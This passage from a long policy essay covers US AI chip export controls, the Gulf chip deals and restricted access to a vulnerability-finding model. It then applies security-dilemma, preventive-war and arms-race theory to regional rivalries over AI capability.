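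Unlike the diffusion rule, the older lists treat India and Pakistan differently. India has been in A:5, the most favoured group, since 2018, while Pakistan has long been on the missile list. An Indian company can therefore usually buy advanced American chips without a licence, but a Pakistani company needs one. This difference comes from decisions American officials made about missiles and nuclear weapons well before AI data centres were a concern, not from an access deal.

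Just Security's suggestion about new licence requirements looks fairly good in retrospect. The official reason for adding the five countries was smuggling, and it may have been the only one, but their governments now depend on licences that Washington can grant or refuse.

The November rule also covers chips that users reach over the internet. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a gap between controls on shipping chips and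 controls on using them remotely.

Congress may tighten the policy further. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) reports that senior members of both parties want chip controls in this year's defence bill, although the executive branch would keep the power to issue licences.

### Pax Silica

Alongside these controls, the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). By June 2026 the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries* (2026). India has also joined, the Free Press Journal reports in *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*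 (2026).

Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed at the start, but it is on the November list of countries that need a licence. The group's funding is also modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a further declaration by the United States and nine partners, with a proposed fund of $250 million, but it is unclear who will pay for it. Qatar's chips alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. For now, Pax Silica looks more like a group that could later decide who gets access than a deal that provides it.

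### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 produced the largest access deals so far. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the official terms for the UAE. G42 would build a 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi. Both governments would tighten checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would have access to the compute.

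The announcement did not specify the number of chips. Just Security cited media reports that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. At full size, the campus could house about 2.5 million chips. Saudi Arabia would get around 1,000 MW of computing power, starting with 18,000 chips, as part of a $600 billion package. The governments did not disclose who could use the Emirati chips remotely, what the United States could inspect, or what would happen if someone broke the rules.

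The chips moved slowly at first, and the first export licence for the UAE covered only data centres run by American companies, with nothing for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 Commerce authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi company. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) puts the limit at 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but reports don't make clear whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. A separate limit for each company fits better with Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which says the approvals would fill a 100 MW data centre in each country.

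Even on that reading, G42 had permission for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought. The same article reports that Commerce approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 runs its chips under a BIS-approved compliance system, and its chief executive promised to match in the United States whatever it builds at home.

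| | Announced or reported | What Washington has allowed | Known deliveries to local companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | A "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips over three years, by Humain's account | Up to 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | Some chips in December 2025 |
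| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full amount | None reported |

Humain's near-term plans are much smaller than its headline figure. Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain agreed with Nvidia to install around 27,000 chips in stages, with large-scale deployment to follow from mid-2027. Neighbouring states can therefore judge Saudi Arabia's progress better from chip shipments than from press releases.

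The position of the UAE changed sharply in July 2026. BIS moved the country out of two groups that raise weapons concerns and into A:5, the favoured group. Most countries in that group can buy advanced chips freely, but in the UAE the benefit goes only to approved buyers, whom Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, divide into three kinds:

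- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, can receive chips and many other sensitive goods without a licence. State-owned companies do not count as agencies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive chips without a licence, but not the other goods.
- Eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can receive both.

G42's permission expires in early April 2027 (the 6th according to Covington, the 10th according to Egan and colleagues) unless the company has become American by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of it. Americans would then own most of the UAE's national AI champion as well as supply its chips, an unusually deep form of dependence.

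The Emirati armed forces' permission to buy chips probably matters more to a rival general staff than G42's does. Under the earlier licences, most of the chips were for American companies and their customers. Now the Emirati military can buy chips directly, and the same rule makes it easier to ship some drones and rockets to the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran.

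Just Security sees few new commitments in return, apart from the promise about G42's ownership, and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It adds that financial ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner may have helped. If personal connections do influence who gets chips, a neighbour without them can't get equal treatment just by meeting the security standards.

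The July rule alarmed people who worry about China, including Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House. He called the UAE a future "back door for China", because Chinese companies could rent chips there that they were not allowed to import. The November rule seems to prevent much of this. The UAE's exemption does not override American controls on how buyers use the chips, and those controls now cover renting significant compute to Chinese companies. Enforcing this will be hard, since a customer can hide its identity by renting through a company registered in another country.

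The Gulf deals have been only partly exclusive. They favour American suppliers, but KSL reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still operate in the UAE, and Emirati money has gone into the French AI developer Mistral's data centre near Paris. The deals have not shut out the other Gulf monarchies. They do leave out Iran, but US sanctions had already cut it off.

### Access to Claude Mythos

Deals for models can be made or undone faster than deals for chips. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. They used it to search their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, in more than fifteen countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

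Press lists of those countries include India, Japan and South Korea but not Pakistan. The published list is incomplete, so a Pakistani organisation may have had access without appearing on it. Anthropic also chose organisations rather than states, mostly ones where a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Pakistan has around 250 million people, so its larger networks might well have qualified. The public evidence does not show whether Pakistan's absence reflects American policy, a failure to meet Anthropic's security requirements, or the order in which the company approached people.

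Anthropic gave this access for defensive work, which is very different from equipping an army. Many of the new partners maintain software used around the world. Fixing a flaw in a common operating system protects users in Lahore as well as Delhi, but fixing software that only one country's power company uses protects only that country.

Still, attackers can exploit a flaw until everyone has installed the fix, and Anthropic says fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Suppose engineers at an Indian power company found a flaw in imported control software that a Pakistani company also used. They could report it to the manufacturer, as the programme intends, or someone in their government could ask them to delay the report. There is no public evidence that this has happened anywhere, but a Pakistani official would have no easy way to rule it out. Anthropic said in June that nobody had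 yet developed safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to everyone.

The order that cut off foreign users came ten days after the expansion, which Anthropic had prepared over several weeks with the US government and others. Cooperating with officials evidently gave Anthropic's partners little protection. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were newer than the Preview, so some partners may have kept the tool they had been using. A partner that had built its daily security work around the newer models would have lost them for 18 days, whereas a data centre that already had its chips would have kept running.

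The November repeal removed the diffusion rule's category for model weights. If Washington wants to restrict another model, it may therefore do so again through an order to one company, with little warning for foreign users.

Access to a particular model gives only a brief advantage. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. By November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, though not necessarily on every kind of attack. Selected organisations had roughly half a year to repair their systems before anyone could download a comparable tool, and those that used the time well are safer for it. Organisations without access had no such head start on attackers.

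### Do the deals divide regions?

Exclusive deals can widen the gap between neighbours while chips are scarce, because a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that another buyer has to wait for. McGuire made this complaint on behalf of American companies, but it applies equally to a poorer neighbour at the back of the queue. Because so many of the terms are undisclosed, a cautious general in a rival state might also count all 500,000 chips a year as Emirati, which is five times G42's reported share.

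The Gulf deals have, however, spread more widely than critics might have expected. Washington authorised chips for the Saudi and Emirati companies on the same day and in the same amount. Qatar's deal came a year later, and Nvidia's plans for Israel followed within days. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states to ask for the exemption that the UAE received in July, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one partner. Competition between customers may therefore push the United States to treat at least its friends equally. Their treatment is still unequal, since Qatar's deal depends on licences and monitoring, which the Emirati armed forces no longer need for chips.

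Hosting the chips also doesn't give a country exclusive use of them. The US Commerce Department advertises the Abu Dhabi campus as a hub for customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area that holds nearly half the world's population and includes Karachi, about 1,300 kilometres away. A Pakistani bank could, in principle, rent American chips there even if it couldn't get a licence to import them, though the customer checks would probably stop the Pakistani army from doing the same.

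Supporters add that a country that cannot get a deal will seek chips from smugglers or Chinese suppliers, without any safeguards. This is a good argument for having conditions, but the published ones mostly protect American technology from China and do much less to protect one neighbour from another. A data centre could pass every inspection while the host's army used it to pick targets in a neighbouring country.

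The effect seems to depend mainly on whether both rivals can buy. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which broke off relations in 2017 and restored them in 2021, now both have access to American chips, and the deals have probably narrowed the gap between Qatar and its larger neighbour. Iran can't buy the same chips, so every shipment to its neighbours across the Gulf widens the gap in compute. India and Pakistan are in between, because Pakistan can apply for a licence that India mostly doesn't need. Pakistan could infer a good deal about American intentions from how long the US took to decide on an application.

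## When a gap makes a rival arm or attack

A government that learns its neighbour will soon get 100,000 advanced chips can ignore the news, arm itself, or attack before the chips arrive. The security dilemma explains why two states that would both rather have peace may still build up arms. The theory of preventive war explains why a state may attack now because it expects to be weaker later, even when it could have had a deal.

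### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. In his account, states that fear attack build up their power, which frightens others into doing the same, and nobody ends up safer. This can happen even if every government is peaceful, because none can be sure that the others are.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states are not always at war. He compared them to the hunters in a story by Rousseau, who can trap a stag if they all hold their positions but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit, just as a state that doesn't trust its neighbours will arm. The strongest pressure to arm is the harm a state would suffer if it alone showed restraint. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to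 see what its neighbour's new weapons are for. Jervis therefore expected small states to feel the security dilemma more than large ones.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the US–Chinese race towards superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. If the paper is right, and the same is true of regional rivals, reassurance could do some good.

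Reassurance can also go wrong. Jervis thought British leaders in the 1930s misjudged Hitler because they believed Germany was merely insecure and were too anxious not to provoke it. A government's worries about its neighbour's AI may be justified.

In Jervis's theory, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence is easier (the offence-defence balance) and on whether states can tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones.

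| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | States can be safe, but may misread each other |
| Forces look different | Aggression can pay, but neighbours get some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

### The offence-defence balance

Jervis asks whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack. If it takes less, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, and each further reply is smaller still until the build-up stops. He separately asks whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, each side has a reason to hurry in a crisis and knows that the other does too.

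AI seems to affect different kinds of fighting differently. Drones make it hard to gather tanks for an assault unnoticed, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that the technologies used in Ukraine have arguably favoured the defence. They think later AI weapons could reverse this.

It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker in hacking. AI has made attacks cheap, but a defender with the same model can search for the flaws first. Which side gains more depends a good deal on who gets the model earlier and how fast defenders install fixes.

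Missiles are probably the most worrying case. A state that can search 10,000 hours of drone footage in five hours has a better chance of finding its neighbour's mobile launchers before they move, and so more reason to strike first. The neighbour might respond by keeping its launchers ready to fire at short notice, which would make any crisis more dangerous for both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers well enough to cancel out a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even by AI far more capable than people. He may well be right about the superpowers, but a regional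 power with a few dozen launchers and little room to hide them has more to worry about.

Governments have a poor record of judging whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 they concluded from Bismarck's quick, easy victories that attack did, so both sides hurried to mobilise, but they then spent four years in trenches. After the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to judge. Generals now drawing lessons about AI from Ukraine could easily make a similar mistake, and a false belief that attack is easier can start a war just as a correct one can.

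### What a neighbour can see

If defensive forces look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening others, and an aggressor reveals its intentions when it starts buying offensive forces. The distinction is often blurred. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Jervis's best test is mobility, since fixed defences such as forts cannot be used to invade another country.

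A neighbour cannot assume a data centre is defensive because it stays in one place, since its output can guide a drone or break into a network a thousand kilometres away. Satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and power lines give a rough idea of how many chips are inside, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. The same chips could handle a bank's customer enquiries and identify tanks on the same day.

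Railways caused the same difficulty. Jervis quotes a 1903 British memorandum about lines that Britain and Russia might build near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it, W. G. Nicholson, thought a British railway would give Britain a "defensive advantage" and a Russian one would give Russia an "offensive advantage". If both countries built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

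Jervis observes that transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain them. Most data centres have plenty of commercial value, which gives neighbours a good reason to stay calm but also makes it easier for a government to hide military use.

The loss of warning time may matter more than the uncertainty. Jervis assumed that a state needs considerable time to acquire offensive weapons and can rarely hide them, so its neighbours can wait for clear signs before they respond. But a government could switch a data centre from civilian to military work in an afternoon. Connecting the data centre's output to aircraft, radios and guns still takes years, so a general staff would learn more from watching a neighbour's drone purchases and exercises than from counting its chips. Hacking needs none of that equipment, so neighbours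 could get almost no warning of it.

One possible remedy is to give each AI chip an extra processor that could prove certain facts about what the chip had done, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Rival states would first have to trust the processor, and Aarne and Petrie think this would eventually require an international body to oversee its design and production.

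### Why a declining state might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is destructive, there should always be some deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting. He finds two main reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach one.

States may disagree about who would win a war, and have reasons to hide the truth. Before their war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere claim and proof would have given away the Japanese plan. AI will probably make such disagreements more common because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

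The other reason is a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two neighbours divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the water of a shared river. One of them is about to become stronger. It would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more water later, but nothing could hold it to that promise. The declining state therefore has to compare war now with a worse bargain later. Four quantities decide the matter:

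- *p* is the declining state's present chance of winning a war, after which the winner keeps the whole prize for good.
- *D* is how much of that chance it will lose by next year.
- *d* is the discount factor, the value today of 1 received next year.
- *c* is what a war would cost it, measured in years of the prize.

A prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today, so fighting now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year, the stronger rival will leave it just enough to make war not worth its while, which is (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. It attacks if fighting now beats this year's prize plus the discounted value of what comes later, which works out as:

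*D* > ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (1 − *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*)

If each side has an even chance of winning (*p* = 0.5), the discount factor is 0.9 and a war costs two years' worth of the prize, the threshold is (0.1/0.9) × (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.08. The declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 8 percentage points in a year.

The reason becomes clearer from what the rising state would have to pay for peace this year.

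| Expected loss by next year | Share of this year's prize needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 2 points | 48% |
| 5 points | 75% |
| 7.8 points | 100% |
| 20 points | 210% |

A sudden 20-point shift in power leads to war, because the rising state would have to concede 210% of the river to avoid it, which is impossible. If the same shift happens in ten yearly steps of 2 points, the rising state can concede enough at each step to keep the peace. The declining state ends up just as weak, but it receives better terms during its decline.

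If war in this example cost 4 instead of 2, fighting would be worth only 1, and this year's prize alone could match that, so no shift, however large, would justify an attack. Neighbours with nuclear weapons are presumably in this position, at least if their leaders expect a war to become nuclear. An attack would also be unjustified if war still cost 2 but *p* had already fallen to 0.3. A gap that is about to open is therefore more likely to provoke an attack than one that has been open for years.

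Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, not necessarily an invasion. In 1914 German leaders saw Russia growing stronger and expected it to push harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise to hold back would have been believable. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it alone caused the First World War, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

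Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism applies to more than preventive war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A first-strike advantage can have this effect, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first. If both states are very patient and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, bargaining breaks down when the shift exceeds about 11 points, whether it comes from the rival's growth or from the advantage of striking first.

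Powell adds a separate way that an arms race can lead to war. Deterring a neighbour indefinitely may cost a state more than the expected cost of a war that removes the threat. Even if two rivals matched each other's AI spending, one might still attack rather than keep paying for deterrence.

Nobody knows whether AI can shift a neighbour's chances of victory by 8 points in a year, because nobody can calculate how much a given number of chips changes those chances. Armies absorb new technology slowly, and chips tend to arrive later than their buyers announce, so most AI gaps probably shift the chances gradually, more like ten steps of 2 points than a single jump of 8. Sudden access to a much better hacking model or a new ability to find hidden missiles might be exceptions.

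But leaders act on what they expect, so an announcement of 500,000 chips a year could frighten a neighbour long before many arrive. This reliance on expectations also makes the theory hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that a proper test needs a measure of the shifts in power that leaders expected, while most data record only the power states had.

A declining state also has options short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that contains the rising state in limited ways, such as strengthening its alliances. A hostile rising state then gains less from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. Preventive war remains rational only if the two sides' goals are known to conflict. This is reassuring for most pairs of states, but less so for the few that have repeatedly fought over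 the same territory.

### Hidden programmes

In Fearon's model, the shift in power happens without either government choosing it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from making it, and peace holds. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret and reveal the new capability only once it is in place. Because the rival knows this, it may attack on suspicion alone.

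Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which targeted weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. David Lake, a political scientist whose account of the war they had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He considers the delay between an investment and its military effect their key innovation, because the rival can attack only during that delay.

The components of an AI capability gap differ widely in how quickly a state can acquire them and how easily a neighbour can see them. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and is hard to conceal, so a neighbour has time to see it and react. Smuggled chips are much harder to see, as the wide range of estimates for China shows. A foreign government can grant access to a closed model overnight, and anyone can copy an open one in an afternoon, so a neighbour has almost no time to attack before the state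 acquires either.

A capability gained instantly can't provoke a preventive attack, because the neighbour has no time to launch one. The suspicion that follows is more dangerous. A state with no secret AI programme would find it very hard to prove this to a neighbour, because the model could be on any disk and the chips could be in another country. A neighbour that attacked anyway would probably hit a visible data centre, which might be the least military part of the state's AI effort.

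### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The attack is a useful test case because it was a preventive strike by one regional power on another's technology. Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. It argued that waiting would be worse, since bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

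The preventive-war argument fits the decision well. An Iraqi bomb would have been a large and sudden shift in power, and Israel could see a deadline approaching. Israel could also expect to lose little by attacking, because Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to open a second front. All the Israeli aircraft returned safely.

It was much less clear that the reactor would have produced a bomb. International inspectors had access to it, French technicians were working there, and several specialists have since argued that its design was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret. Saddam Hussein may have wanted a bomb, as Israel believed, but Israel may have overestimated how soon this reactor would give him one.

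The 1981 raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is still disputed. Its defenders say it set Iraq back by years, and that Saddam might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid had made matters worse in the long run. She found that Iraq's work towards a weapon had lacked firm political backing before the raid. Afterwards Saddam committed himself to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists have questioned his reliability.

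Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. But in Fearon's model war settles the dispute for good, whereas the raid destroyed one site and left Iraq with its scientists, its oil money and a stronger motive. The raid also led Iraq to hide its work, and inspectors discovered the size of the enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. By the logic of Debs and Monteiro, a strike on a visible programme can create the conditions for a later war over a hidden one.

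An attack on a data centre would probably have similar limits. Most of the engineers would survive, as would copies of any open-weight model. The chips would be harder to replace, especially for a state that needs a foreign licence to buy them, so the delay might depend less on the attacker than on whether the supplier agreed to send more.

### Can a large gap keep the peace?

Statistical studies of past wars give some reason to think that large gaps are safe. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) examined pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger. The obvious explanation is that the weaker state gives in without fighting because it knows it would lose.

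Bremer found that whether two states were neighbours mattered more to their risk of war than any other condition, and much more than the balance of power between them. A large gap makes war between neighbours less likely, but they are still more likely to fight than states on different continents.

In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Douglas Lemke tested his regional version of power transition theory. He worked out which states could reach each other with an army, given distance and terrain, and treated each such group as a small international system with its own leading power. In South America, the Middle East, East Asia and Africa, he found broadly the same pattern that others had found among the great powers, with war more likely when the local challenger was dissatisfied and roughly equal to the leading power. The pattern was weaker than among the great powers, and Africa had fewer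 wars between states than the theory suggests.

These studies measured national power with an index of population, city dwellers, iron and steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending, but not AI. A state with ten times its neighbour's compute therefore does not necessarily have ten times its power. A wide AI gap can even make two neighbours more equal overall, if a small, rich state uses AI to make up for having fewer soldiers than a much larger neighbour. In power transition theory, moving closer to parity raises the risk of war. Averages may also be a poor guide to the rivalries that matter most, since, as Kempkey and colleagues note, about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of conflict.

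The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because Bremer and Lemke mostly compare gaps of different sizes, while Fearon and Powell study how fast a gap is expected to change. In the worked example, the declining state attacks only while its chances are still good and about to get worse. Once its chance of winning has dropped to 30%, it stays at peace, but its yearly share of the prize falls from 30% to 10%. Its government might find this intolerable and seek a patron or its own nuclear weapon, either of which would shift the balance again.

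Power transition theory and the preventive-war model differ more sharply on who starts the war. Power transition theorists usually expect the rising challenger to start it, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state does. If a state that lags in AI makes progress, it might become confident enough to challenge the leader, or the leader might attack to stop it from catching up. In Fearon's model, a leader with an 80% chance of victory has a threshold of only about 4 points, because it has more to lose than an evenly matched rival.

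### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed basing peace between the United States and China on the threat of preventive attack. It calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If either country came close to building AI that would let it dominate the other, its rival would wreck the project. The rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to build such AI.

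According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat requires both sides to have clear red lines that they can monitor, and each must believe that the other is able and willing to attack. Security at the AI projects must be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to monitor the projects and sabotage them.

Critics doubt that the superpowers could meet these conditions. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. It also questions whether either side's intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more confident about spying, at least by China, which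 it expects could follow technical developments inside American projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if developers learned to keep saboteurs and hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left, and a crisis could quickly turn nuclear.

Some of these problems are smaller for regional powers. Most have only a few large data centres, often within range of a neighbour's drones and short-range missiles, and Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf have shown that a regional power can reach them. Covert sabotage also has a regional precedent in the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's enrichment programme without ending it, and Israel had a superpower's help.

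Drawing the red line would be much harder. No regional power is close to building superintelligence, and most buy their AI, a few thousand chips at a time, for largely civilian uses. A government that threatened war over its neighbour's next shipment would have to explain why that one mattered when the last one did not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". India and Pakistan, also both nuclear-armed, would face the same difficulty over much less threatening AI.

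The threat of sabotage would also be one-sided in most regions. The state with more data centres has more to lose if both sides attack them, so the weaker side would be threatening the stronger one. The stronger side could respond with better hacking tools, or by attacking something other than data centres. It would have good reason to spread its chips over smaller, hardened sites, as the UAE has begun to do, instead of giving them up.

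Much of a neighbour's AI capability would in any case be beyond the reach of an attack. A closed American model runs mainly on servers in the United States, and a missile strike cannot destroy every copy of an open model. A regional power would have to attack the supplier or persuade it to stop in order to cut its neighbour off from either. Many of the data centres it could reach belong to American companies, and destroying one of those could bring the United States into the war on the neighbour's side.

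## What counts as an arms race, and whether AI fits

A government that fears its neighbour's lead in AI is much more likely to increase its own spending than to attack its neighbour's data centres. If the neighbour then spends more too, newspapers will probably call it an arms race, a term they now use for almost any competition involving AI. Scholars use the term more strictly, and by their usual tests no pair of regional powers is clearly in an AI arms race today. But scholars designed those tests with battleships and missiles in mind, so the tests could easily miss an AI arms race.

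### The usual tests

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in terms that analysts can check against military budgets, and Scharre (2021) applies his definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. For Wallace, an arms race takes place between states whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other and whose capabilities are roughly comparable. Both states increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4–5% a year after inflation normal. He expected more than 10% in an arms race, and sometimes 20–25%.

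Other scholars set the threshold elsewhere or do without one, but most require rapid growth of some kind. The condition of comparable capabilities fits many regions poorly. India spends nearly eight times as much on its military as Pakistan, yet few people would say that this alone rules out an arms race between them. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, uses a looser definition, in which a lasting rivalry leads two hostile powers to compete in acquiring military capability. It seems sensible to drop comparability and keep rivalry, mutual reaction and abnormal growth.

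A state that replaces worn-out fighter jets on schedule is modernising, even if it hopes the new ones will beat its neighbour's, because it would have bought them anyway. But outsiders can rarely be sure what a government would have done without a rival. Smith quotes the critic Dieter Senghaas, who thought the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious" and attributed most armament to domestic causes.

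Commercial competition is easier to recognise in AI than an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives most AI development, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Bego finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now seek contracts from the US and allied defence ministries, which has made the boundary between commercial and military competition less clear.

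States also buy AI for prestige. Ragab (2025), in *Regional competition for AI*, describes Egypt's plan to become the AI hub of the Middle East and Africa by 2030, and Israel's use of AI exports to build quiet relationships abroad. Governments that want prestige need others to notice their AI projects, so they announce them early and with large round numbers. An army that wants to deter its neighbour also has to make its capabilities known, but one that hopes to surprise its neighbour keeps them secret.

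Most real programmes mix these motives. *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, by the German research group PEASEC, finds that AI policy combines economic, security and status motives. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose calling the competition between the United States, China and the European Union a "geopolitical innovation race". The phrase would suit competition among the Gulf monarchies quite well, but perhaps not competition between India and Pakistan.

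### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Call two rivals North and South, and let *x* and *y* be their levels of arms, which Richardson measured by annual military spending. Each state has one equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

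d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

The left-hand side of North's equation, d*x*/d*t*, is the speed at which its arms are growing. It depends on three terms:

- *ay* is North's reaction to South's arms. The larger *a* is, the more North adds for each unit South has.
- −*mx* is restraint. Arms are expensive and tiring to keep up, so the more North already has, the less it wants to add.
- *g* is grievance, meaning what North would add even if South had no arms at all. It is negative if North is content.

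South's equation works in the same way, with *b* for its reaction, *n* for its restraint and *h* for its grievance.

Suppose North acquires one extra unit. South eventually adds *b*/*n* units in reply, and North then adds *a*/*m* units for each of those, so North's original unit leads it to add another *ab*/*mn*. If *mn* > *ab*, this is less than one, so each round of replies is smaller than the last and the build-up stops. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, derives this condition and the levels at which the two states settle:

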